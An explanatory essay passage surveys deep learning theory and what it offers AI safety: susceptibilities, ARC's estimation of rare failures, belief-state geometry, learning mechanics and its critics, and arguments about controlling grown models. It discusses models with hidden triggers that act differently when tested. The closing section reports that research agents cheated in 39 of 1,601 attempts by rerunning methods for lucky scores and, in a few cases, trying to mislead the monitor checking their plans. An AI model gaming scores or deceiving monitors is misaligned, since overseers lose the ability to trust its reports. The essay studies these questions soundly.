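Hoogland hopes to cause such changes as well as detect them. He and his colleagues measure what physicists call a susceptibility, the rate at which a property of a model responds to a small change in its training data. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and this frequency has a susceptibility of 0.5 to the share of code in the training data. Raising that share by one percentage point should raise the frequency of harmful answers to about 2.5%.

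Researchers can estimate susceptibilities by slightly changing the weights of a trained model, without retraining it. When Hoogland's group measured how pairs of ImageNet photographs affect each other, aquatic mammals, snakes and birds formed separate groups, though nobody had supplied that hierarchy. In a small language model, a similar measurement separated the attention heads responsible for induction from the others.

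The final aim, which Hoogland calls patterning, is to choose training data that gives a model specified values and abilities. Patterning would meet the hardest of the four demands on a theory, but in September 2025 it was still mostly a hope. Hoogland described one early experiment in which a colleague changed the training data to try to remove a feature, as biologists disable a gene to find out what it does.

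A susceptibility is a slope, so it is reliable only for small changes. Hoogland suggests that a few correction terms might be enough for larger changes, but admits this would take some luck. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed GPT-4o's behaviour a great deal, and it's unclear whether a slope measured beforehand would have predicted the change.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

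The most common objection to singular learning theory is that its theorems are about Bayesian learners, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weighs every region at once, while gradient descent starts at one point and moves in small steps, so it can stay in the broad region indefinitely if a ridge separates that region from the narrow one. The theory also leaves out the learning rate, which limits how sharply curved a region gradient descent can settle in, as Cohen and colleagues found. Finally, the free energy formula predicts jumps as the number of examples grows, but the stages in the small language model appeared as the number of training steps grew.

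Hoogland acknowledges the gap but says a theory of gradient descent itself is too difficult for now, so his group derives predictions for a Bayesian learner and checks whether they hold for real networks. This is a sensible way to discover useful measurements, and the detected stages are evidence that λ measures something real. But the predictions are only as trustworthy as these tests, most of which involve small models.

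Joar Skalse's 2023 essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* raises a different objection, which would apply even if networks were perfect Bayesian learners. The learning coefficient depends on how weights encode functions. Nothing in the theory guarantees that the functions with the most encodings suit real data, and one could design a model in which they do not. Sterkenburg and colleagues found much the same gap in Wilson's account of simplicity.

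### Failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, concentrates on rare failures. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of a billion. A developer who tests it on a million conversations has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer would need about three billion tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and about 100 billion to measure its rate to within 10%.

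The rate can also rise after release. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Inputs that reveal this date would be extremely rare in tests today but normal in 2032.

ARC wants to calculate these rates from a model's weights. A simpler calculation shows why that might be possible. We can work out how often thirty fair coins will all land heads without throwing them a billion times. Each coin halves the chance, so the answer is 1/2³⁰, about one in a billion. This assumes the coins are independent. If a hidden magnet makes them all land heads once in every thousand throws, the true rate is about a million times higher.

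ARC's method starts from this presumption of independence and corrects it wherever someone finds a reason for the parts to act together, such as the magnet. ARC first called the resulting calculations heuristic explanations and now usually calls them mechanistic estimates. They don't have the guarantees of compact proofs, so they can take into account that some errors probably cancel.

ARC illustrates how its approach differs from sampling with a problem about whole numbers. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score for all numbers up to 2³⁰. If someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 score +1, sampling gives an estimate of (60 − 40)/100, or 0.2. ARC's approach starts at zero, because there is no reason to expect more of one kind, and treats the 100 results as information about those 100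 numbers only. Its estimate is then 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002, which is much closer to the true average.

The rule is never to assume that a model's unexamined behaviour resembles what has been observed. This matters most for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### Calculating what a random network will do

ARC has made this approach work for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for plain networks of stacked layers with random weights. The method calculates a network's average output without running the network on any input.

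For example, if the inputs to a single ReLU unit follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. For a whole network, Wu and colleagues calculate the average and spread of the values in one layer, and how those values vary together, then use these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. After the first ReLU layer, the values no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the more detailed versions of the method also track the main departures from it.

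For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as Wu and colleagues' method to reach the same accuracy. With four hidden layers, it needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that at any fixed depth their method outperforms sampling if the network is wide enough, though the proof covers only polynomial activation functions. The method often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimised the software.

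The researchers also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. They compared their method with sampling about 5,700 inputs, which took a similar amount of arithmetic. Sampling is nearly useless for events much rarer than one in 5,700, because a set of that size usually contains none. The new method had a typical error of under 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000, and it outperformed all the alternatives they tried for events as rare as about one in 50 million. Failures with a probability of one in a billion are well beyond that range.

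If the method could be extended to real models, developers could use it to reduce the risk as well as measure it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes training a model to lower the estimated probability of a disaster, even if that disaster never occurred during training. As a first step, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

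ARC has since announced a contest for better methods on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, calls producing such methods for trained networks "remarkably hard".

### The difficulty with trained networks

Training makes parts of a network depend on one another, so a method that presumes independence can fail badly. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Many are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

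One network with ten weights receives only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. If each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, a perfect network would change its answer exactly along the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. ARC found from the weights that this network's boundary is slightly tilted, because two multipliers that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. The network is wrong in the thin wedges between its boundary and the diagonal, which make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about one part in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to this. Estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

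ARC has not yet fully explained a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers. Its researchers found that some units store the largest number seen so far, while others store the largest with one position left out, which helps to identify the second-largest number. But they could explain only five of the 16 hidden units, and they couldn't use this partial explanation to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

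For trained language models, cruder methods work better so far. Hilton's team tried several ways of estimating how likely rare outputs are in transformers with one to four layers. Importance sampling was the most accurate, ahead of methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. It runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely, then corrects for that choice.

No efficient inspection of finished weights can find every structure in a network, so ARC plans to follow the network throughout training and record each new structure as it forms. No one has yet shown how to do this, even for a simple non-trivial case.

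### What an explanation can take for granted

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the full plan can succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he points out that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation of GPT-2 has to include this as a brute fact. But if explanations can include brute facts, "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to" might count as one, and a deceptive model would then go undetected.

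An automated search for explanations would also need a rule for when to stop. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded better explanations could waste compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the facts that reveal deception.

In replies posted under the essay in 2026, ARC said that an explanation should take only facts about the data as given and derive everything the network computes from them. A search that prefers simple facts could start from the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" in text, but it wouldn't start from the claim that a model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC has not yet tested this answer on a model trained on real text.

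In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to run the organisation in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation takes little more work than producing the behaviour by training. If the approach is not going to work, he sees a significant chance that ARC will learn this within six to twelve months.

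### Belief states in a transformer

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics, studies what an observer must remember about a process in order to predict it. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues used computational mechanics to calculate a pattern, then found that pattern inside a trained network.

Suppose a machine prints one letter at a time and has two hidden modes. In mode A it prints X 80% of the time and Y 20%. Mode B reverses these percentages. After each letter, the machine has a 10% chance of switching modes. An observer who knows these rules but can't see the mode should update their estimate of the current mode as follows.

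| Letters seen so far | Belief that the machine is in mode A | Chance that the next letter is X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| X | 74% | 64% |
| X, X | 84% | 70% |
| X, Y | 43% | 46% |

The observer needs to remember only the belief, because it contains all the information in the past letters that helps predict future ones. With two modes, a belief is a point on a line segment, and with three it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one mode.

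Shai, Riechers and colleagues used a process with three hidden states, called Mess3, and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the current state after seeing different sequences of symbols. Plotted as points in a triangle, these beliefs form a fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol and recorded its residual stream, the set of values that each layer reads and adds to. They then searched this activity for a flat, two-dimensional slice that matched the calculated beliefs, and found one that closely resembled the fractal. The match was closer when the transformer's loss was lower.

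Here the researchers derived the geometry from the process that generated the data and then looked for it in the network, whereas theorists explained the sines and cosines of modular addition only after they had been found. This makes the result one of the best examples of a first-principles prediction about a network's internals. However, a good fit shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Nanda's team tested their explanation of modular addition more severely by removing parts of the network and measuring how much its performance fell.

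A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the process themselves, so they knew its rules. Nobody knows the equivalent rules for English, and its hidden states would have to include the subject of the text, the writer's opinions and much else. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, and a full belief needs a probability for each combination. Language models don't have room for a million values at each token, so they would have to approximate. To make predictions about them, the theory would have to derive which approximation they learn.

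### How large a model each theory has reached

In this research, singular learning theory has been applied to the largest models. In 2025 Kreer and colleagues used a related method to estimate how individual training examples affect the predictions of language models with billions of weights. Results that explain more about a network come from much smaller networks.

| Programme | Result | Size of the network |
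|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Estimated the influence of individual training examples | Billions of weights |
| Singular learning theory | Matched stages of training to new skills | About 3 million weights |
| ARC | Calculated average outputs more cheaply than by sampling | About 590,000 random weights |
| ARC | More or less fully explained a trained network | 32 weights |
| Computational mechanics | Predicted internal geometry from the data process | A small transformer trained on a three-state process |

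GPT-3, released in 2020, had almost 60,000 times as many weights as the language model in which researchers matched stages to skills. The gap is probably wider for current models. Christiano notes that anyone can give GPT-5.6 simple maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can calculate that success rate by analysing how the model works.

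## The 2026 case that a theory is emerging, and its critics

Theorists have usually worked on one part of deep learning at a time, such as infinitely wide networks or scaling laws. In April 2026, fourteen of them argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the parts are beginning to fit together. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". Most of them had just finished their doctorates. The lead authors, Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin, say in a podcast by Imbue, an AI company that supported the research, that the paper grew out of a week in a cabin in the Berkshires.

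The group began by writing down advice for newcomers, such as to look for solvable models and to take limits wherever possible. They then noticed that each piece of advice had already led to some successes, and turned the list into five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, such as infinite width.
- Simple empirical laws describe some aggregate quantities, such as test loss.
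- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training.
- Networks with different designs and data turn out alike in many ways.

The group picked the approaches they found most promising, and Kunin says the list is not a survey of the whole field. The list is therefore better evidence of what theory can achieve than of how often theory succeeds.

### The motion of the weights

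Simon and colleagues describe training in terms similar to those of mechanics, the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects. The weights move through the space of all possible settings in a direction determined by the gradient, and settle near a minimum of the loss.

The comparison has some mathematical content, because certain quantities stay constant during training, much as energy does in mechanics. In the taxi formula with two weights, *fare = a × b × distance*, doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves every fare unchanged. This symmetry implies that *a*² − *b*² stays constant if gradient descent takes very small steps. If training starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, this difference is 3. Many pairs of weights give the right price of 3 pounds per kilometre, but the only positive pair that also keeps the difference at 3 is *a* ≈ 2.20 and *b* ≈ 1.36. We can therefore calculate where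 training will end without running it. Networks with ReLU units or attention have similar conserved quantities, though ordinary training makes them drift slightly, in ways theorists can predict.

For large networks, the group wants to predict aggregate quantities rather than individual weights. These include the test loss, the sharpness of the loss, and the overall arrangement of a network's internal activity. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues found a regularity in that arrangement, called neural collapse. By the end of training, a network that sorts photographs into categories represents all the training photographs in one category by nearly the same point in its last hidden layer. The points for different categories are equally far apart, so three categories form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. Theorists later showed that this arrangement is the best one when training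 includes a small penalty on large weights. But the triangle is the same whatever the three categories are, so we can't learn from it how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

Engineers can use some of these results directly, for example to adjust the learning rate when they change the batch size. Suppose they make each training batch four times as large. Four steps with the old batches would have added up four gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate. One step with the large batch uses the average of those gradients, so it needs a learning rate four times as high to move the weights about as far. This works as long as the gradient changes little over the four steps. For Adam, theorists have argued that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so it would only double.

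Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to start from the ingredients of training, make quantitative predictions, and specify where it stops working. They expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, which would include those Abbe and Sandon built to imitate other algorithms.

### Physics, biology and psychology

The paper compares learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. The group thinks all three levels of study are necessary and places learning mechanics furthest from psychology.

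This division of labour limits what learning mechanics could do for safety. Predicting a network's loss is part of its physics, but predicting its behaviour in unfamiliar situations is mostly part of its psychology, so even a complete learning mechanics might not be enough to predict that behaviour. Simon defends the approach in Imbue's podcast by arguing that, although quantum physics alone can't explain thought, scientists need atomic physics to explain why neurons fire.

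The most likely benefit for safety is therefore indirect, through interpretability. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activity, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Theorists might be able to derive when these assumptions hold. Interpretability researchers, in turn, give theorists specific things to explain. In 2025 Kunin, Simon and others studied networks that start with tiny weights and whose loss falls in steps, staying level between drops. They described each drop as the network learning a feature, and used this account to show why a network trained on modular addition learns sines and cosines. Kunin is now studying other tasks whose structure he knows in advance, and hopes the account will eventually predict features that nobody has found yet.

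### Whether different networks learn the same representations

Kunin points out that if networks had nothing in common, each would need its own theory. The whole argument therefore depends on the evidence that they do share something.

Some of the best evidence comes from diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In an experiment that Kunin describes, researchers trained two diffusion models on different sets of pictures and then gave both the same noise. With enough data and large enough models, both produced the same picture. Models that had merely memorised their training pictures could not have done this, because they would have memorised different ones. In another experiment, models with different architectures turned the same noise into nearly identical images. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, adds that the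 two sets of pictures have to be broadly similar. A model trained only on red images could never produce the same picture as one trained only on blue images.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues went further and proposed that as models improve, they converge on the same representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of a dog and a written description of it would be two shadows of the same dog.

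A representation here is the list of numbers a network computes for an input at one of its layers. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They couldn't compare the numbers directly, because each network arranges them differently, so they compared which items each network places close together. Suppose a vision model picks out the ten pictures closest to a picture of a dog, and a language model picks out the ten captions closest to the dog's caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the score for the dog is 0.3. Language models that predicted text better had higher average scores, although they had learned from text and the vision models from images.

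The highest average was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Chance would give roughly 0.01 with about a thousand items to choose from, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is just noise.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Suppose two networks represent each item by a single number:

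| | Dog | Wolf | Apple | Pear | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 10 | 11 |

Both networks put the dog next to the wolf, the apple next to the pear and the car next to the lorry, so their nearest neighbours match perfectly. But Network A puts animals close to fruit and far from vehicles, and Network B does the opposite. The correlation across all fifteen distances between items is about −0.09, which is practically no agreement.

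Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gröger and colleagues that the apparent convergence of real networks depends crucially on the measure. Some measures tend to give larger networks higher scores regardless of what the networks have learned. Once Gröger's team corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about close neighbours remained. Kunin also warns that very different things can look alike in a space with many dimensions. For example, with 1,000 pictures and 1,000 numbers per picture, a suitable set of weighted sums can usually turn one network's numbers into any others, even random ones. A perfect match would then be no evidence that the networks are similar unless it also held for new pictures.

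Simon expects that networks will turn out to be similar by some definitions and different by others, and thinks finding the right definition matters more than a yes-or-no answer. That is reasonable, but it makes universality weaker evidence for a coming theory than the pairs of identical pictures suggest, because researchers don't yet know exactly what the theory would have to explain.

If representations do converge, safety researchers could apply some of what they learn from one model to others. But two models with similar representations may still behave very differently. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can drastically change a model's behaviour by strengthening directions that the model already had.

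### What would count against the programme

The paper lists ten open problems that Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve within a decade, including how to calculate the exponents of scaling laws in advance. If most are still open in 2036, the group will have been wrong at least about the pace. Their broader prediction that there will be a theory is hard to refute, since one could still arrive later.

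They also propose the discretization hypothesis, which gives a name to something many theorists already assumed. Engineers who simulate flowing water divide it into a grid of small cells, because a computer can't handle infinitely many points. A finer grid takes more computation and gives a more accurate answer. According to the hypothesis, a real neural network is likewise a coarse version of an ideal network with infinite width and depth, trained in infinitely small steps. If finite width changes a result by 1/width, the change is 0.1 for a network ten units wide and 0.0001 for one ten thousand units wide, which Simon gives as a typical width for a large language model.

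The hypothesis would explain why larger networks usually do better, and it would justify studying infinite networks to learn about real ones. Simon says he has shown that it holds for random feature models, which are simple models whose hidden units don't learn. For networks that learn features, nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely.

The group would consider the hypothesis false if finite size gave networks a general benefit they couldn't get any other way. Feature learning once looked like such a benefit, until μP restored it at infinite width. Large training steps also looked beneficial because they steer training towards lower sharpness, which sometimes improves generalisation. But central flows reproduce that steering on a smooth path.

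Both cases favour the hypothesis, but they also show how difficult it would be to refute. A critic who found a new benefit of finite size would have to show that no change to the infinite network could match it, and a defender could always try another change.

### Few uses, and no account of any one network

In *Quick Paper Review*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan praised the paper for stating its case clearly but was not persuaded by its title. He thought the group had argued more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be useful or broad.

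Chan's main complaint was that theorists have mostly used learning mechanics to explain facts that experimenters already knew, and to produce more learning mechanics. This is a fair criticism of much of the work. Researchers found scaling laws, neural collapse and the edge of stability by experiment, and the explanations came later or are still incomplete. Explaining a known fact can still test a theory if the theory also yields numbers that nobody used to build it, as central flows did for the size of the swings during training. But this is a weaker test than predicting something nobody has seen, because theorists who know the answer can keep adjusting their assumptions until they reach it.

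Chan made an exception for μP but argued that engineers could have found it by experiment or from a simple toy model. He also said that the engineers he had talked to did not find the academic theories useful for large language models. Simon, however, said on Imbue's podcast that μP was in heavy use around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that its ideas are now part of how engineers think about scaling. Neither offered evidence that an outsider could check.

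Another criticism is that nobody could use learning mechanics to work out what algorithm a particular network has learned, so it would not help someone audit a model for hidden behaviour. Simon and colleagues would probably accept this, since they leave such work to the biology and psychology of networks. Chan argues that a theory with these gaps, however successful, would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole, and he is right to insist on the difference when the goal is to control advanced AI.

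### The Sun before nuclear physics

Chan also discussed the random-label experiments of 2016 in a post called *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. In a comment on the post, the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob argued that physics had once looked much like deep learning theory does now. He imagined people in the early twentieth century who feared that the Sun would destroy the Earth. They could solve the hydrogen atom but not most real materials. They had rough rules for the light that hot objects give off, and Newtonian and relativistic limits that each covered part of the problem. None of this explained the Sun, but physicists who kept improving these tools eventually explained it. On this view, a theory explains only small fragments until it reaches a critical mass, so a lack of big successes doesn't mean that researchers are on the wrong track.

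Chan answered that physicists at that time knew far more about the Sun than this. Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin had worked out the composition of stars' atmospheres by 1925. Physicists also knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they can form, and Arthur Eddington had proposed that this lost mass powers the Sun. By *E* = *mc*², turning a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules, so converting a tenth of the Sun's mass would let it shine at its present rate for about ten billion years. Lord Kelvin, who knew nothing of nuclear energy, had estimated the Sun's age at about 20 million years. Chan doubts that any amount of further work with nineteenth-century physics would have corrected him.

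Chan compares scaling laws to the statistical relations that astronomers had found between the brightness and temperature of stars. In this comparison, deep learning has only a very rudimentary equivalent of knowing what the Sun is made of or where its energy comes from, because nobody can identify the mechanism by which gradient descent produces capable systems. He wants more investment in theory, but he thinks a new approach should either contain a clear new insight, as relativity did, or produce interesting experimental results. He credits singular learning theory, the Alignment Research Center and computational mechanics with such insights, and complains that learning mechanics has instead adopted less ambitious goals.

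Vaintrob conceded the historical point. His analogy to early physics is still a good reply to anyone who expects a young theory to explain everything at once, but it gives little reason to expect success. We remember the toy models of early physics because they led to successful theories, and a field that never produced one could have had toy models too.

Within days, however, Chan had become slightly more positive, as he wrote in a comment under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. He had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang. After more reading, he realised that Yang had built on earlier research at Google Brain into how signals grow or fade as they pass through a random network. That research already contained special cases of one of Yang's main theorems. Chan concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress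 and led to predictions that experiments confirmed, and he said he would now recommend it to mathematically minded newcomers. He still thought that theorists had given engineers little besides μP, and he considered it far from established that any theory will explain why networks generalise or which features they learn.

### A theory of data

A commenter under *Quick Paper Review* drew a different lesson from the shortage of practical results. Deep learning theory is already quite sophisticated, the commenter argued, so if it still explains little about the largest language models, the missing part is probably a theory of data. In physics, some behavior depends little on a material's details, and very different substances all behave like gases under the right conditions. Other behavior depends heavily on details, as the load that breaks a metal beam depends on that beam's flaws. Most successes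 of learning theory concern the first kind of behavior, such as how to keep signals at a reasonable size. What a language model can do may depend much more on the details of its data. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the three tasks' loss functions.

Chan replied that the theory of 2016 was also sophisticated but failed, and that the random-label experiments had already shown that an explanation must involve the data. He also asked why a theory of data would be more useful. The commenter had appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, but these require a suitable inductive bias in the learner as well as structure in the data, since, as Chan pointed out, a rock won't generalise from any amount of training data.

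Simon and colleagues say the field needs both theories, and they count both as part of learning mechanics. In the podcast, Simon leans towards the commenter's view. Like Lillicrap and Kording, he thinks most of the complexity is in the data. He would like to find an idealised network with no hyperparameters left to choose, so that theorists could study how data alone shapes what the network learns.

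Theorists do have some simple models of data. In one of them, the output depends on a single combination of the inputs. For instance, the record of a taxi ride might contain a thousand facts, but the fare depends only on the distance plus a multiple of the waiting time. Theorists have proved that networks with rich training can discover such combinations and therefore need fewer examples than lazy ones. However, the proofs assume that the inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and text is nothing like that.

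Cagnetta and colleagues came closer to real language by calculating a scaling exponent from how correlations between words fade with distance. But word counts and correlations would barely distinguish the insecure-code examples from the version in which users wanted the code for a class, which caused far less misbehaviour. To predict that difference, a theory of data would also have to cover why a person might be asking for the code.

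### If AI finds the theory first

Some people object that human theorists needn't bother, because AI will explain deep learning before they do. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are already useful, and that AI is unlikely to solve the whole problem suddenly and on its own. They add that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. Chan considers this their weakest reply to sceptics, mainly because he doubts that present theory is useful.

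The claim that AI won't develop a theory of deep learning on its own has become harder to defend as models have moved from competition mathematics to research problems. Deep learning would also suit an automated theorist unusually well, because an AI system can train a small network in minutes, record every weight and check a formula against the result. A theory in medicine might take years to test.

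Proving theorems is only part of the work, though. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but a valid proof doesn't show that real networks meet its assumptions. Someone also has to decide what is worth proving. Theorists derived the sines and cosines that networks use for modular addition only after Nanda and colleagues had found them in a trained network. AI systems may still be weak at this sort of judgement, since METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. But it would be rash to assume that AI systems will stay weak at it.

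People could also benefit from a theory they hadn't discovered themselves. If an AI system proposed a formula for scaling exponents, researchers could test it on new datasets without trusting the system. It would be much harder to do the same with a system's theory of its own rare failures, because they happen too seldom for tests to confirm the theory. Researchers would have to check the derivation instead, which they could do only if they understood it.

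## Whether AI can be controlled without being understood

People have often controlled things they couldn't explain, so controlling AI may not require a theory of deep learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that ignorance of what goes on inside advanced AI is unusually dangerous, though they drew very different conclusions. Incidents and experiments in 2026 have tested parts of their reasoning.

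### Grown, not designed

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers choose the training procedure, but gradient descent produces the mechanisms inside the model, and nobody understands most of them. In this sense developers grow AI systems instead of designing them.
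2. Training selects for behaviour. Many different drives would lead to the same good behaviour during training, so a capable model will probably end up with drives that its developers didn't intend.
3. A model far more capable than people could act on those drives in ways that people couldn't stop.
4. Developers can learn from failures only while their models are too weak to defeat them, so their methods have to work the first time on a model that is strong enough.
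5. Without understanding what is inside a model, nobody can know that methods developed on weak models will work on much stronger ones.
6. Developers therefore can't reliably control very capable models that they have grown.

The claim about unintended drives relies on a comparison with evolution. Our ancestors needed energy-rich food, and evolution gave them a taste for sweetness. While fruit and honey were the main sweet foods, that taste led to the same meals as a desire for energy would have, so the original data fitted both possibilities, as with the two taxi firms. People now satisfy the taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

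Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued more mildly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He agreed that AI systems are grown and that people who can't see inside them will struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. He thought extremely capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and wanted researchers to develop something like a medical scan for models before then. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more capable AI, whereas Amodei thinks people can't stop the technology but can steer it. Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that a scan wouldn't be enough, because people could know that a model plans to do harm and still not know how to build one that won't.

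Many critics accept that developers grow their models and don't understand them, but disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much developers can learn from weaker models. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano agreed that nobody can learn from a failure that ends human control, but objected that people can still learn a great deal from experiments and smaller failures before that point. Developers will have had years of practice if strong models fail in much the same ways as weak ones, but that practice may not help if strong models fail in new ways.

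### Medicines and boilers

Medicine is the best precedent for control without understanding. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it works only in 1971. In 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin as a treatment for tuberculosis. Of the 55 patients who received it, 4 died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. The doctors could show that streptomycin worked without knowing how it stops bacteria from making proteins, which biochemists worked out later.

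Testing also failed badly at times. A German company sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957 without checking its effects in pregnancy, and the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Governments demanded much stricter tests only after this disaster. The new rules then protected people for decades before researchers explained the defects by identifying the protein responsible in 2010.

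Steam boilers also became safer through rules and testing. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state introduced boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. The code required every new boiler to be tested with water at one and a half times its maximum working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test usually leaks or cracks instead of exploding.

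However, the people who wrote the code did have a theory. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

stress = pressure × radius / thickness.

Boilers are a good precedent for codes and inspection but a weaker one for doing without theory. A boilermaker could calculate a boiler's safety margin before it was lit, whereas no developer can calculate how close a model is to misbehaving. For example, a boiler with a radius of 0.75 metres, walls 12 millimetres thick and a pressure of 1 megapascal, about ten times atmospheric pressure, has a stress of 62.5 megapascals in its walls. The steel of the time broke at about 380 megapascals, roughly six times that stress, and the code required at least five times.

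### Ten failures reduced by experiment

The strongest support so far for the experimental approach comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already automated similar repairs.

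For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on a single chip. The agents then saw the scores, read one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. If a model was honest in 40% of test cases and training raised this to 85%, the method closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75%. The researchers combined scores from several tests using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%, and closing none of the gap on just one test gives zero overall.

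For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception they averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. That comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

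The agents mostly improved published techniques by repetition, without anyone having to explain why models deceive or flatter. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers.

Chen and colleagues also tried using a weaker model to correct a stronger one, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 scored 156 on Epoch's index and Opus 4.8 scored 158, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 15 points a year. The result supports Christiano's view for small steps between models but provides little evidence about large ones.

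The methods may also have had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged other abilities, but their tests could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was small enough to be chance, but a fall in every case looks more like a real side effect.

The agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents reran the same method to try for a lucky score, though a few tried to mislead the monitor that checked their plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

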